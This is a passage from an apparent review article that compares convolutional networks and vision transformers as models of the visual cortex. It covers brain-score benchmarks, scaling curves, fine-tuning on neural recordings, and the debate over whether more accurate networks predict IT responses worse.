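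The regions that the network came to match last are the ones that grow most between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. They also tend to be thicker, respond more slowly and contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training might model some aspects of how the cortex matures. But these properties tend to change together from sensory to higher cortex, so the correlations are not independent evidence. All the brain recordings also came from adults.

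These results are not evidence that attention matches the brain better than convolution, because the researchers controlled the training only of ViTs. The published version also tests seven other networks, including CNNs, and reports similar encoding, spatial and temporal scores after training. The scores varied more between networks before training, which fits Kazemian's finding that architecture made a large difference among untrained networks. It is still unknown whether CNNs' match to the brain develops in the same order as DINOv3's.

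Whether a network's layers match brain regions in order may depend more on its training task than on its architecture. Yang (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, found that networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks and images could have similar scores even when their layers corresponded to brain regions in very different ways. The layers of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, followed the order of the visual areas, while the layers of networks trained to classify or segment images did not consistently follow it.

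### The EEG comparison by layer and time

Baghel and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records from electrodes on the scalp and can follow brain activity as quickly as MEG. They found that deep CNN layers predicted the EEG responses worse than deep ViT layers did. They used 16,540 pictures to fit the regressions and another 200 to test them. Each test picture appeared 80 times, which made the averaged responses unusually reliable.

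Both kinds of network predicted the EEG best between 60 and 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The best layer of each CNN reached a correlation between 0.636 and 0.654, and those of the two ViTs reached 0.629 and 0.660. When the researchers combined all the layers of each network, the CNNs scored slightly higher, at 0.659 to 0.677 compared with 0.640 and 0.656 for the ViTs. From about 200 milliseconds onwards, the ViTs' later blocks predicted the EEG better than deep CNN layers did, and at some electrodes the match lasted until 400 or 500 milliseconds.

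Two pairs of networks help to separate the effects of architecture and training. ResNet-50 and MoCo-v1 share a convolutional architecture, but only ResNet-50 learned from labels. Their combined scores were almost identical, at 0.670 and 0.673. The other pair is two versions of CLIP, one built on a ResNet and the other on a ViT. The ResNet version scored 0.659. The ViT version scored 0.640 when the regression used every token, but only 0.476 when it used just the token that summarises the whole image. That drop is more than eight times the difference between the ResNet version's score and the ViT version's score with every token.

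Baghel and colleagues propose that learning to sort images into categories makes a CNN's deep layers discard information that the brain retains. Their results count against this as the main explanation, because the deep layers of MoCo-v1 and the CLIP ResNet also declined, though neither model learned to classify. Loss of spatial detail is a simpler explanation, since the ViTs also did worse with their patches pooled. A fairer comparison of deep layers would give both architectures the same number of spatial positions.

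### Inanimate objects and synthetic images

Newer architectures do not always match the brain better than AlexNet. In *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025) reused Konkle and Alvarez's 72 everyday objects. They compared AlexNet with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and with the networks that ranked highest on Brain-Score's neural benchmarks in April 2025. The top-ranked networks included both ViTs and newer CNNs such as ConvNeXt.

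AlexNet matched the brain scans of ten people at least as well as every other network in all three regions studied, and in most comparisons it was significantly better. In the front part of the object-selective cortex, all the networks left much of the reliable variation unexplained.

AlexNet also equalled or beat the newer CNNs, so this result does not show that convolution is better. The choice of objects and method may explain part of the result. Whether an object is animate is the largest source of variation in these regions, so a set without animals or people tests finer distinctions. Torres Diaz and Alvarez also used RSA without reweighting, whereas most of Brain-Score's neural benchmarks fit a regression. The 2024 study of 224 networks did not find AlexNet ahead on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which includes animate things.

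*A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (2026) compares encoding models based on AlexNet and on a ViT trained to classify images. On images similar to those used for fitting, AlexNet predicted lower visual areas better and the ViT predicted higher ones better, with differences of up to 10 percentage points of explained variance. On synthetic images unlike those used for fitting, the ViT predicted both lower and higher areas better, by up to 25 points.

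However, we can't infer much about attention from comparing one ViT with one CNN from 2012, because the two differ in many other ways. A modern CNN might have beaten AlexNet by just as much.

### Comparing scores when the training differs

A single transformer that predicts V4 and IT as well as good CNNs is enough to show that a network can reach that score without a CNN's stack of local filters, whatever images and training the transformer had. It is much harder to say which architecture is the better model, because training can change a score by as much as the networks differ. In IT, CrossViT with both changes scored 0.009 higher than VOneResNet-50, but those changes had raised its score by 0.047, so without them it would have scored below the CNN.

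The training images matter too, and more of them is not always better. Ren and Bashivan compared versions of two CNNs, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, trained on different image collections. The versions trained on about a million ImageNet pictures predicted V4 responses to both natural and synthetic images better than those trained on CLIP's 400 million captioned pictures or on 3.5 billion pictures from Instagram. The training tasks also differed, so the pictures alone may not explain the result. Still, a ViT trained on one of these collections and a CNN trained on another could score differently even if their architectures were equally good models.

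Equal scores are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect only what the networks have in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and images. The dimensions that recurred across networks were the most similar to human brain responses, and keeping fewer than ten of them from each network hardly changed its similarity to the brain. A CNN and a ViT could therefore score nearly the same because they share these dimensions, even if the rest of what they compute differs.

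The method that links a network to the brain can also affect the result. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2026) used attention in this link instead of a fixed linear map. For each picture, the attention weights determine which positions in the network's feature map contribute to the prediction for a given brain region. This improved predictions for several feature networks. Attention may therefore be useful partly because it selects information from a feature map, whatever kind of network produced it.

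How much these problems matter depends on what the network is for. *Only Brains Align with Brains* distinguishes between using a network as a tool to predict responses and treating it as a model of the brain's computations. A high score on suitable images may be enough for a tool, even if nobody knows whether the score came from attention, adversarial training or better data. To support a claim that the cortex computes more like a CNN than a ViT, or the reverse, researchers need to compare CNNs and ViTs with the same training, using a measure that can detect differences between networks with equal scores.

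## What happens to the difference between architectures as training grows

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch to measure how the match to the ventral stream changes with network size and the number of training images. They chose the training images, which gave them much more control than researchers have when they study downloaded networks. When trained on few images, ResNets predicted ventral stream recordings clearly better than ViTs. With about a million images, the difference almost disappeared.

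### The networks and the tests

Five of the six network families were convolutional, including EfficientNet, which was designed to recognise objects with little computation. The counts and sizes below come from the inventory that Gokce and colleagues published with their 2026 follow-up.

| Family | Networks trained | Parameters (millions) | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 217 | 0.15–181 | Shared |
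| EfficientNet | 87 | 5.3–9.1 | Shared |
| AlexNet | 30 | 61 | Shared |
| CORnet-S | 30 | 53 | Shared |
| ConvNeXt | 128 | 0.58–198 | Specific to the family |
| ViT | 128 | 0.44–304 | Specific to the family |

Some of the range in size came from altering standard designs. For example, Gokce and Schrimpf made 22 versions of an 18-layer ResNet with widths from a sixteenth to four times the usual, and another 11 with different depths.

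Each network learned to classify photographs from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection of more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects people encounter. The researchers used either a full collection or a subset with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category, so the smallest training set had 565 images. They repeated the training with three random seeds for the subsets with 1, 10 and 100 images per category.

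They then scored every network on five Brain-Score benchmarks. Four were the usual tests of forward predictivity, with texture images for V1 and V2 and Majaj and Hong's object images for V4 and IT. The fifth tested behaviour. They trained a classifier on each network's features for 2,160 labelled images, then used it to name the objects in 240 others. A network scored well if its pattern of confusions resembled that of primates. They divided each score by the highest value possible on that benchmark.

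Gokce and Schrimpf chose the layer for each brain area using networks trained on a full dataset, then used the same layer in networks trained on subsets. This could understate the scores of networks trained on small subsets, especially ViTs. Raugel and colleagues found that the match between the order of a ViT's layers and the order of brain areas develops during training, so the best layer in a fully trained ViT may not be the best in one trained on a thousand images.

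### Scores before and during training

ResNets and EfficientNets predicted neural responses fairly well with random weights, and their scores rose steadily as they trained on more images. ViTs and ConvNeXts started lower and hardly improved until they had much more data. The curves fitted to these two families include an added constant because a standard power law could not describe this flat start.

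The early advantage applied only to neural scores. Every network, including the ResNets, began with a behavioural score near zero. Kazemian and colleagues similarly found that their untrained CNNs predicted IT well but categorised scenes poorly.

CORnet-S did better than both the feedforward CNNs and the ViTs when images were scarce, but its lead shrank as the training sets grew. Recurrence and convolution therefore both seem to improve sample efficiency, meaning that a network needs fewer images to reach a given score.

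More training raised scores more for later stages than for earlier ones, with the largest gain for behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. Architecture alone gets a network closer to its final score in V1 than in IT, as one would expect from Farahat's results with untrained CNNs.

The number of images a ViT needs also depends on what it is learning to do. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 with labels and with two label-free methods, SimCLR (which is contrastive) and DINO (the forerunner of DINOv3). The ViT reached a given neural score in far fewer training steps without labels than with them, while the ResNet improved at about the same rate with all three methods. Training with category labels, which give a network little information per image, may therefore explain some of the ViTs' slow start in the main experiment.

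### ConvNeXt and the transformers

The slow starters included both convolutional networks and transformers. With few training images, ConvNeXt, a CNN, lagged behind the ResNets, as the ViTs did.

Gokce and Schrimpf attribute this to a weaker inductive bias in ConvNeXt, but they did not test which part of its design is responsible. The local filters and shrinking feature maps that it shares with a ResNet are evidently not enough to guarantee good results with little training. The cause could be a feature it borrows from transformers, such as a first layer that cuts the image into patches.

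The training procedure could also explain why ConvNeXt and ViT improved slowly. They were the only two families with their own procedures, and a procedure developed for a million images may work badly with a few thousand. This would not explain why they scored poorly before training began, but their starting weights might, because the method for setting them differs between architectures. Training a ConvNeXt with the ResNets' procedure, and a ResNet with ConvNeXt's, would help to separate these explanations.

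ConvNeXt also resembles transformers after full training. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 networks trained on ImageNet, combining seven measures of how similar two networks' features are. ConvNeXts grouped with Swin and with ViTs that had learned by filling in hidden patches of an image, rather than with older CNNs. ResNets trained without labels were closer to ViTs trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels. Whether two networks both use convolution is therefore a poor guide to how similar their features are.

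### The fitted curves

Gokce and Schrimpf summarised the effect of training with two curves. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in units of 10¹³, the neural score is

S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

and the behavioural score is

S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

The first number in each formula is the score the curve approaches as training grows without limit. The exponent sets how quickly the gap between the curve and that score shrinks.

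| Training operations | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The first hundredfold increase in training adds about 0.07 to the neural score and the second adds about 0.03. On the fitted curve, any amount of further training would add at most another 0.03. The researchers fitted these general curves without ViTs and ConvNeXts trained on fewer than 300 images per category, so the low end of the neural curve describes the other families and would be too high for a ViT trained on little data.

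The behavioural curve rises much more steeply over the same range, and its limit is a perfect score. That limit is much less certain than the rise itself. Consider a different curve that levels off at 0.8:

S = 0.8 − 1.39C^(−0.09)

It also gives 0.19 at 10¹⁷ operations and 0.54 at 10²¹, and between those points it stays within about 0.01 of the published curve. Scores from real networks vary too much to distinguish the two, although only one predicts perfect agreement with primates.

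Even if the published curve is right, a perfect score is impractical. Reaching 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, a hundred billion times as many as 10²¹. This estimate is sensitive to rounding because the exponent is so small. An exponent of 0.055 gives about 10³⁴ operations, and 0.065 gives about 10³¹.

The trend may not continue. Behavioural scores have so far risen with accuracy on ImageNet and EcoSet, but a network that becomes more accurate than primates will stop making some of the errors that raise its behavioural score. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

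### More images, larger networks and other kinds of training

Adding training images improved the scores more than enlarging the networks did. In a joint fit of network size and number of images, the best number of images grew in proportion to C^0.7 and the best number of parameters in proportion to C^0.3, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, a network should train on about five times as many images and have about twice as many parameters. Within a family, larger networks also needed more images to reach the same score. A large ViT and a small ResNet trained on the same modest set of images therefore differ in size as well as architecture, and both differences favour the ResNet.

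The match to the brain also depended on the kind of training image. An 18-layer ResNet trained on about 11 million photographs from a larger version of ImageNet scored close to what the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted. Training on Places365, a dataset of scenes, produced lower scores than the same number of varied object photographs would have. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits barely improved the match. If data can replace built-in structure, they must be varied enough for the network to learn that structure.

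Other kinds of training did not remove the plateau. The neural scores of ResNets trained with SimCLR also levelled off, while their behavioural scores kept rising. Brief adversarial training raised the scores of ResNets, but only along the existing curve. The researchers also tested 94 downloaded networks, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2 trained on much larger datasets, and found a similar limit.

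### The same networks on eight datasets

The first study relied on two small sets of recordings, so its plateau could have been specific to those data. Gokce and colleagues therefore scored the same networks on eight datasets. Three, including TVSD, contain recordings from macaque neurons, and the other five contain fMRI, EEG or MEG from people. The researchers also checked their fitted curves against 12 downloaded ViTs and ConvNeXts that they had not used in the fitting, some of them trained on more than 2 billion images.

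Scores levelled off in every dataset, and the downloaded networks followed the predicted curves. The height of the plateau varied with the recording method, and was higher for TVSD and the Natural Scenes Dataset than for EEG and MEG, even after correction for noise. The plateau also appeared with RSA and a related measure, so ridge regression alone is unlikely to have produced it. The trends were weaker with the basic forms of these two measures.

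The architectures' scores converged with more training here as well. CORnet-S scored high and the ViTs lagged after little training, but some ViTs later passed CORnet-S. This extends the original result to new brain data, but it is not an independent test of the training because most of the networks were the same. The ConvNeXts and ViTs were also still trained with different procedures from the other networks.

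Among ImageNet-trained networks that were at least 40% accurate, the neural score still rose with recognition accuracy, but more slowly than among weaker networks. Accuracy in this group correlated at 0.67 with the neural score averaged over all eight datasets. For IT, however, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that the fit declined as accuracy rose.

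Three very different networks also had similar overall scores: an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a model trained on video and a model that answers questions about pictures. The ResNet did best on recordings from neurons and on EEG, and the question-answering model did best on fMRI and MEG. An average over datasets can therefore hide differences that depend on what the recordings measure.

### Training on neural data

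If more photographs no longer help, recordings from the brain might. Gokce and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning networks, which means continuing to train them for a short time on a new goal. They first fitted a ridge regression from the network to the recordings and froze its weights. They then adjusted the network itself to reduce

L = λ₁L_image + λ₂L_neural

where L_image is the network's error in classifying ImageNet photographs, L_neural is its error in predicting neural responses, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. Training alternated between photographs and recordings so that the network would not forget how to recognise objects.

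Fine-tuning usually improved the match to the brain, but not by much. The average score of a small ViT rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A large ViT's score rose from 0.539 to 0.547. Most gains grew with the number of neural samples and had not levelled off even with all the available data. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, which slightly lowered the average score.

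The improvement carried over to animals and people other than those who supplied the recordings. Fine-tuning on one dataset generally raised scores on others by up to 0.01 or 0.02, even across recording methods. Scores fell when the researchers paired the images with the wrong responses, so the networks had learned something from the real pairing. Recordings from later visual areas helped more than recordings from V1.

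Architecture again made a difference when the models were trained on brain data. On most datasets the small ViT gained more than a ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt, which gained little and sometimes got worse. ConvNeXt therefore behaved like a ResNet here, although it had behaved like a ViT when photographs were scarce. Gokce and colleagues suggest that a ViT adapts more easily because less of its structure is fixed. That may be right, but the gains are too small to give much practical reason to prefer one architecture.

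The researchers also infer that the plateau reflects the limits of training on photographs, not a limit of the architectures. Fine-tuning improved the score by only 0.006, which shows that the score can change but is too small an improvement to strongly support this inference.

### More data for the regression

The largest gains came from fitting the regression to more data, without changing the networks. Every dataset's score rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in the number of pairs of images and neural responses. The curves predict limits above 0.9 for TVSD, around 0.8 for the Natural Scenes Dataset, and 1 for the other four datasets tested. These predictions call for the same caution as the behavioural curve. The exponent for one EEG dataset was only about 0.05, so its score would approach 1 only with enormous amounts of data.

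Like Adeli and colleagues, Gokce and colleagues also tried replacing the linear map between network and brain with an attention step, which helped in some cases. They followed it with a small linear map for each subject and brain area. This raised the TVSD score from 0.801 to 0.844, or to 0.846 when subjects shared the attention step. With the shared step, the average over six datasets was 0.527, compared with 0.516 for the linear map. The shared step also needed about a tenth as many parameters, but scores were slightly lower on MEG and one EEG dataset.

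*OmniMouse* (Willeke et al., 2026) found a similar dependence on neural data in models of mouse visual cortex. The recordings used cover 3.1 million neurons in 73 mice, yet more recordings still improved the models. A score from a dataset with a few thousand images may therefore depend as much on how well the researchers could fit the regression as on the network.

On TVSD, changing the link improved the score by 0.045, several times the average gain from fine-tuning. This affects comparisons between architectures, because two good networks whose scores differ by 0.01 or 0.02 could easily swap ranks under another link or with more data.

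### Two explanations for the convergence

One explanation is that convolution gives a ResNet some useful structure from the start, and a ViT learns that structure from images. Raghu and colleagues saw part of this happen in large ViTs, which learned to attend locally only when they had enough training images. On this account, fully trained ResNets and ViTs score alike because they have come to compute similar things. Convolution would then matter much more for explaining how a visual system learns than for describing the adult system.

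The other explanation is that the benchmark cannot distinguish between good networks. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different measures separate families of networks, including older CNNs, ViTs, Swin and ConvNeXt. For each measure, it took the difference between the similarity of networks within a family and the similarity of networks from different families, then divided it by the spread of the values. The result was 3.95 for RSA and 2.02 for linear regression. Regression therefore makes different families look more alike than RSA does, and most brain scores come from regression.

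This does not settle the question, because Wu and colleagues assumed that a good measure should separate the families, and they acknowledge that different families may really converge. If a ResNet and a ViT score as similar, the measure could be failing to detect a difference, or it could be insensitive to differences that don't affect the information in their features.

The benchmarks may fail to separate two good networks that make different mistakes, even though they can separate weak networks from good ones. Their scores reflected the number of training images, the difference between photographs and digits, and the early lead of ResNets over ViTs. The networks in the first study also had room to improve, since their neural scores levelled off at less than half of the maximum.

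A stricter test does find such differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compares 47 networks with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. On ordinary scores, CLIP was among the best networks with either a ResNet or a ViT. Under regression, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region, which leaves little room for any network to stand out.

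The stricter test compares profiles of scores. For V1, for example, the researchers measured how closely one person's V1 responses matched each visual region in another person. They then calculated the same profile for the network layer that best matched V1 and correlated the two profiles. Networks with equivalent scores for a region often had different profiles, so networks with equal scores need not have converged on the same computations. No network matched the brain's profile as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, had the highest ordinary scores, but its profile matched the brain's poorly for most regions. Because the networks also differed in their training, this result is not evidence against transformers in general.

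Both explanations can be partly true, since they concern different parts of the curve. If the benchmark fails to separate good networks, the similar scores after long training are little evidence of whether ResNets and ViTs compute alike. The ResNets' early lead is harder to dismiss, because a benchmark that makes networks look too similar would tend to hide such a lead.

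## Models that recognise objects better but predict IT worse

Some results suggest that, above a certain accuracy, networks that recognise objects better predict IT less well. After 2014, many researchers expected every improvement in object recognition to bring a better model of IT. Neural scores that level off as training grows also count against this expectation.

### The correlation of 0.92

In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.92 between ImageNet accuracy and overall Brain-Score. This supports the expectation less strongly than it seems to, because behaviour made up a third of the overall score and the correlation covers only networks below 70% accuracy. A later paper, however, quotes it as a correlation with IT responses. For IT alone, across all levels of accuracy, the correlation is 0.80 in the preprint's text and 0.72 in a figure.

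Many of the weaker networks were small relatives of AlexNet saved at various stages of training, so part of the correlation probably reflects the difference between partly trained and fully trained networks. The best of these small networks classified 48% of ImageNet images correctly and scored 0.592 in IT, while PNASNet classified 83% correctly and scored 0.590.

Schrimpf and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and the overall score among networks above 70% accuracy. For the 18 such networks in their table, accuracy and IT fit correlate at only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few networks. More accurate networks did not yet predict IT worse.

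The researchers concluded that further progress might need guidance from neuroscience. They also warned that the highest score a model can reach might be below the noise ceiling, because neurons differ between monkeys and a single model may be unable to predict them all.

### Fourteen photographs, mapped point by point

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) revisited the question with newer networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They first plotted the scores of 104 networks on three IT datasets from the Brain-Score platform. The Pareto front, which is roughly the best IT score that any network reaches at each level of accuracy, sloped downwards among the most accurate networks in all three datasets.

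One possible explanation was that networks better adapted to ImageNet photographs might be worse at handling grey objects pasted onto backgrounds, as in Majaj and Hong's images. A linear classifier could tell those images from ImageNet photographs with 98.7% accuracy. Linsley and colleagues therefore turned to recordings that Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone had published in 2020. Those recordings used colour photographs that the same kind of classifier could barely distinguish from ImageNet (56.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%).

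Those recordings came from two macaques with electrode arrays in parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The arrays recorded 32 neurons from a middle region and 31 from a region further back in one monkey, and 32 from the middle region in the other. Each monkey saw a different set of only 14 photographs. While the monkey looked at a red dot, a photograph appeared repeatedly for 200 milliseconds, each time in a different position. The neurons responded to an area of the visual field only 1–3° wide, so each position exposed them to a different part of the photograph. The average response at every position gave a map of which parts of the photograph drove each neuron.

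Linsley and colleagues divided each photograph into patches to match these positions, which gave 4,046 patches for the first monkey and 1,134 for the second. (The paper describes grids of 16 by 16 and 7 by 7 positions, but these totals imply 17 by 17 and 9 by 9.) They fitted a partial least squares regression to the patches of all but one photograph, then predicted the responses to the patches of the remaining one. They scored the network by the rank correlation for its best-predicting layer, divided by the noise ceiling.

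The researchers could not use the usual ceiling, a neuron's consistency with itself, because the monkeys had not seen each patch repeatedly under the same conditions. They used the neuron's highest correlation with any other recorded neuron instead. This ceiling would be too low for a neuron unlike the others recorded, making its corrected score too high. The problem affects every network, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the networks' ranking.

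### The trade-off across 135 networks

The 135 networks consisted of 62 CNNs trained on ImageNet alone, 25 ViTs, 23 networks trained on additional images, 10 trained with self-supervision and 15 trained to resist noise or adversarial changes. Linsley and colleagues report that IT fit fell as ImageNet accuracy rose in all three sets of recordings, and that the result held in other time windows. Networks with attention, extra training data, self-supervision or adversarial training showed the same trade-off.

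The paper's own example shows a weaker effect than its title suggests. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted IT as well as a very large ResNet with 84.9%, so the more accurate model in this pair did not predict IT worse.

The maps suggest what goes wrong. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects and to cues that usually accompany a face, whereas the best-fitting units of the large ResNet responded strongly to the background. Self-supervised and adversarially trained networks had the same problem. The maps show where in the picture these networks' predictions fail, while an ordinary score would show only that they predicted less well.

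The neurons also used context, so using it is not in itself an error. But the networks relied on parts of the scene that had little effect on the neurons' responses. Training a network only to name the object in a photograph does not discourage this. If boats usually appear on water, water is useful evidence for a boat.

### Training networks on human importance maps

Linsley and colleagues considered two explanations for the trade-off. Networks might be learning the wrong features from their images and training, or their architectures might be growing less like the cortex. They tested the first explanation by changing what the networks learned while keeping familiar architectures.

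They used the neural harmonizer, a training method some of them had developed earlier. It uses importance maps for about 200,000 ImageNet photographs, collected through ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object. The harmonizer, which uses no neural recordings, penalises a network for relying on parts of a picture other than those people highlighted.

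The network's own map is the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, as in the experiments that design images for neurons. Training reduces

L = L_class + λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

where L_class is the classification error, g is the network's map and φ is the human map. P_i converts a map to one of several levels of coarseness, so that the two must agree in broad outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales a map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the superscript plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The last term keeps the network's weights θ_j small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

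Suppose people rate four regions of a picture at 8, 2, 1 and 1. Rescaling and removing negative values leaves about 1.7, 0, 0 and 0. A network with gradients of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 gives the same result and incurs no penalty for mismatch, although its gradients are ten times smaller than the ratings. If its gradients were instead 1, 1, 2 and 8, the result would be about 0, 0, 0 and 1.7, and training would push the network to rely more on the first region. For photographs without a human map, only the classification error and the penalty on large weights apply.

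The main text lists six harmonised networks: four CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (LeViT and MaxViT). On average, they predicted responses significantly better than the best of the 135 ordinary networks in all three sets of recordings, and explained 50–60% of the variance. The harmonised MaxViT was generally good at predicting which parts of a photograph would drive the neurons.

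The researchers also broke down the predictions of two ResNet-50s into the image features behind them. In the harmonised network, faces, heads and arms accounted for most of the predicted activity. In the ordinary one, the most important features were backgrounds, oriented edges and a mixture of head, body, arm and hand parts. Experimenters could test this difference by showing monkeys the features separately.

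Linsley and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in architecture is a much smaller problem than the way researchers train networks. The improvement in both CNNs and transformers supports part of this. If convolution or attention had caused the trade-off, changing only the training should not have removed it. But LeViT and MaxViT both contain convolutions, so they are weak evidence about standard ViTs. (The appendix lists a standard ViT in place of LeViT, and elsewhere gives the number of harmonised networks as 14.)

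The tests also compared each harmonised network with the best ordinary one, which was trained differently. A fairer control would be the same network trained the same way but without the human maps.

### A much smaller gain on pictures of objects

The appendix does make that comparison on Brain-Score's standard IT recordings, with seven networks.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy before | IT score before | IT score after harmonising |
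|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT | 78.6% | 0.541 | 0.543 |
| VGG-16 | 67.2% | 0.523 | 0.524 |
| ConvNeXt | 74.3% | 0.519 | 0.524 |
| EfficientNet | 75.4% | 0.506 | 0.508 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| ViT | 73.2% | 0.493 | 0.499 |
| LeViT | 74.9% | 0.472 | 0.473 |

Harmonising raised every network's score, but by 0.006 at most. The gap between the best network, MaxViT, and the worst, LeViT, was 0.069, more than ten times as large. On these recordings, the choice of network mattered far more than harmonising it. This does not favour convolution, since MaxViT and LeViT each combine it with attention. MaxViT was both the most accurate network and the best model of IT, so seven networks are too few to show the trade-off reliably.

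The choice of neurons may explain why harmonising helped so much more with the other recordings. People who highlight the useful parts of an animal often choose its head. Training on their maps could therefore make a network more sensitive to heads and faces, which is what neurons in face-selective regions respond to. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that face regions could bias their results, since ImageNet has no face category, although many of its photographs contain faces. They point out that the trade-off also appeared in the three Brain-Score datasets, but harmonising did not bring the same large benefit on the one where they tested it.

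Another weakness is the small number of photographs. The four thousand patches are not independent, because neighbouring patches show parts of the same object and background. The results generalise from 13 photographs to a fourteenth, and one unusual photograph could noticeably affect them.

In the appendix, networks trained on EcoSet scored only 0.05 to 0.11 on the first monkey's middle region, far below any network trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet gave good results on the standard benchmarks in Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments. Either EcoSet lacks something in ImageNet that helps networks predict these neurons, or the scores depend heavily on details of the test.

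The choice of layer is less of a concern. Picking the layer that scores best on the test data could favour deep networks, which have more layers to choose from. When Linsley and colleagues chose the layer on separate data, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.97 or 0.98.

### Three benchmarks in 2025

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, restated the argument with hundreds of networks and three benchmarks. On Brain-Score's IT recordings, the best scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where a recurrent CNN explained about half the variance. The best scores fell as accuracy increased further.

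The second benchmark reused the point-by-point recordings, with a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture and for which human accuracy is known. About 30% of the networks (111) matched human accuracy, and four surpassed it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small CNN from 2019. The third benchmark compared networks' importance maps with people's. Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet and dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which relied on background textures and even on labels visible in the picture.

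The first two of these reuse the recordings behind the 2023 result, and the third concerns human behaviour, so they are not three new tests of that result. Agreement with human maps is also uncertain evidence about neurons. Ahlert and colleagues compared 69 measures of alignment, including agreement with these maps, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198.

Linsley, Feng and Serre also estimated how much each design choice contributed to IT fit, which is the new analysis that matters most for comparing CNNs with ViTs. They split the networks at the turning point into a less accurate and a more accurate group. Accuracy and the size of the training dataset both mattered in the less accurate group, but none of the factors mattered in the more accurate group, including the use of convolution or attention, the number of layers or parameters, and the training data. This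 may mean that architecture is irrelevant to IT fit among the most accurate networks. But if their IT scores differ little, there is not much variation for any design choice to explain.

The authors expect better models to come from more lifelike training, for example in simulated environments that change over time. They suggest that a less constrained network, given suitable data and goals, might learn some of the strategies that others build in through recurrence. They are more doubtful about features such as the cortex's orderly maps and the noise in its neurons. Yamins and Schrimpf, whose work had encouraged the original expectation, helped edit the paper.

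### A decline or a plateau

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2026) provides independent support for a decline. It measures whether the images that are easy or hard to classify from a network's responses are also easy or hard to classify from those of a monkey's neurons. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because two observers can both distinguish cars from chairs 90% of the time and still be unsure about different pictures.

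For every pair of categories, Qian and colleagues found the direction in a network's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is called its decision variable. For cars and chairs, for example, it measures how car-like or chair-like the network's response to the image is. They did the same with V4 and IT activity from the Majaj and Hong recordings, then correlated the network's decision variables with the neural ones within each category. They corrected for noise by splitting the neurons and the network's units into halves.

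The two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was only 0.29, and more accurate networks had lower correlations (r = −0.70). Networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. Adversarially trained networks averaged 0.27, even though such networks had controlled V4 and IT neurons better than ordinary ones in the image-design experiments. The adversarially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69, so adversarial training seems to produce a shared way of classifying images that differs from the monkeys'.

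Qian and colleagues work in a different laboratory and used a different measure, but their data come from the same monkeys and images as Brain-Score's IT benchmark. They also tested only the layer just before the category scores. As accuracy rises, that layer may become more specialised for ImageNet's thousand categories while earlier layers still match IT as well as before.

The clearest evidence against a general decline comes from Gokce and colleagues, who found that neural scores rose slowly with accuracy among networks at least 40% accurate. This can be reconciled with a decline above the proposed turning point of 70%, because many of those networks fall below 70% and their improvement could outweigh the decline. Gokce and colleagues also averaged scores over eight datasets, most of them from humans, whereas Linsley and colleagues studied macaque IT. In V4, Ren and Bashivan found no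 significant trend in either direction.

The fall may also look larger than it is because Linsley and colleagues summarise their data with a Pareto front, which follows the networks that best predict IT at each level of accuracy. The best of a large group tends to score higher than the best of a small one. If scores followed the same bell curve at every level of accuracy, the best of 100 networks would on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about one. Only four networks exceed human accuracy, so the front could drop there even if accuracy had no effect on IT fit.

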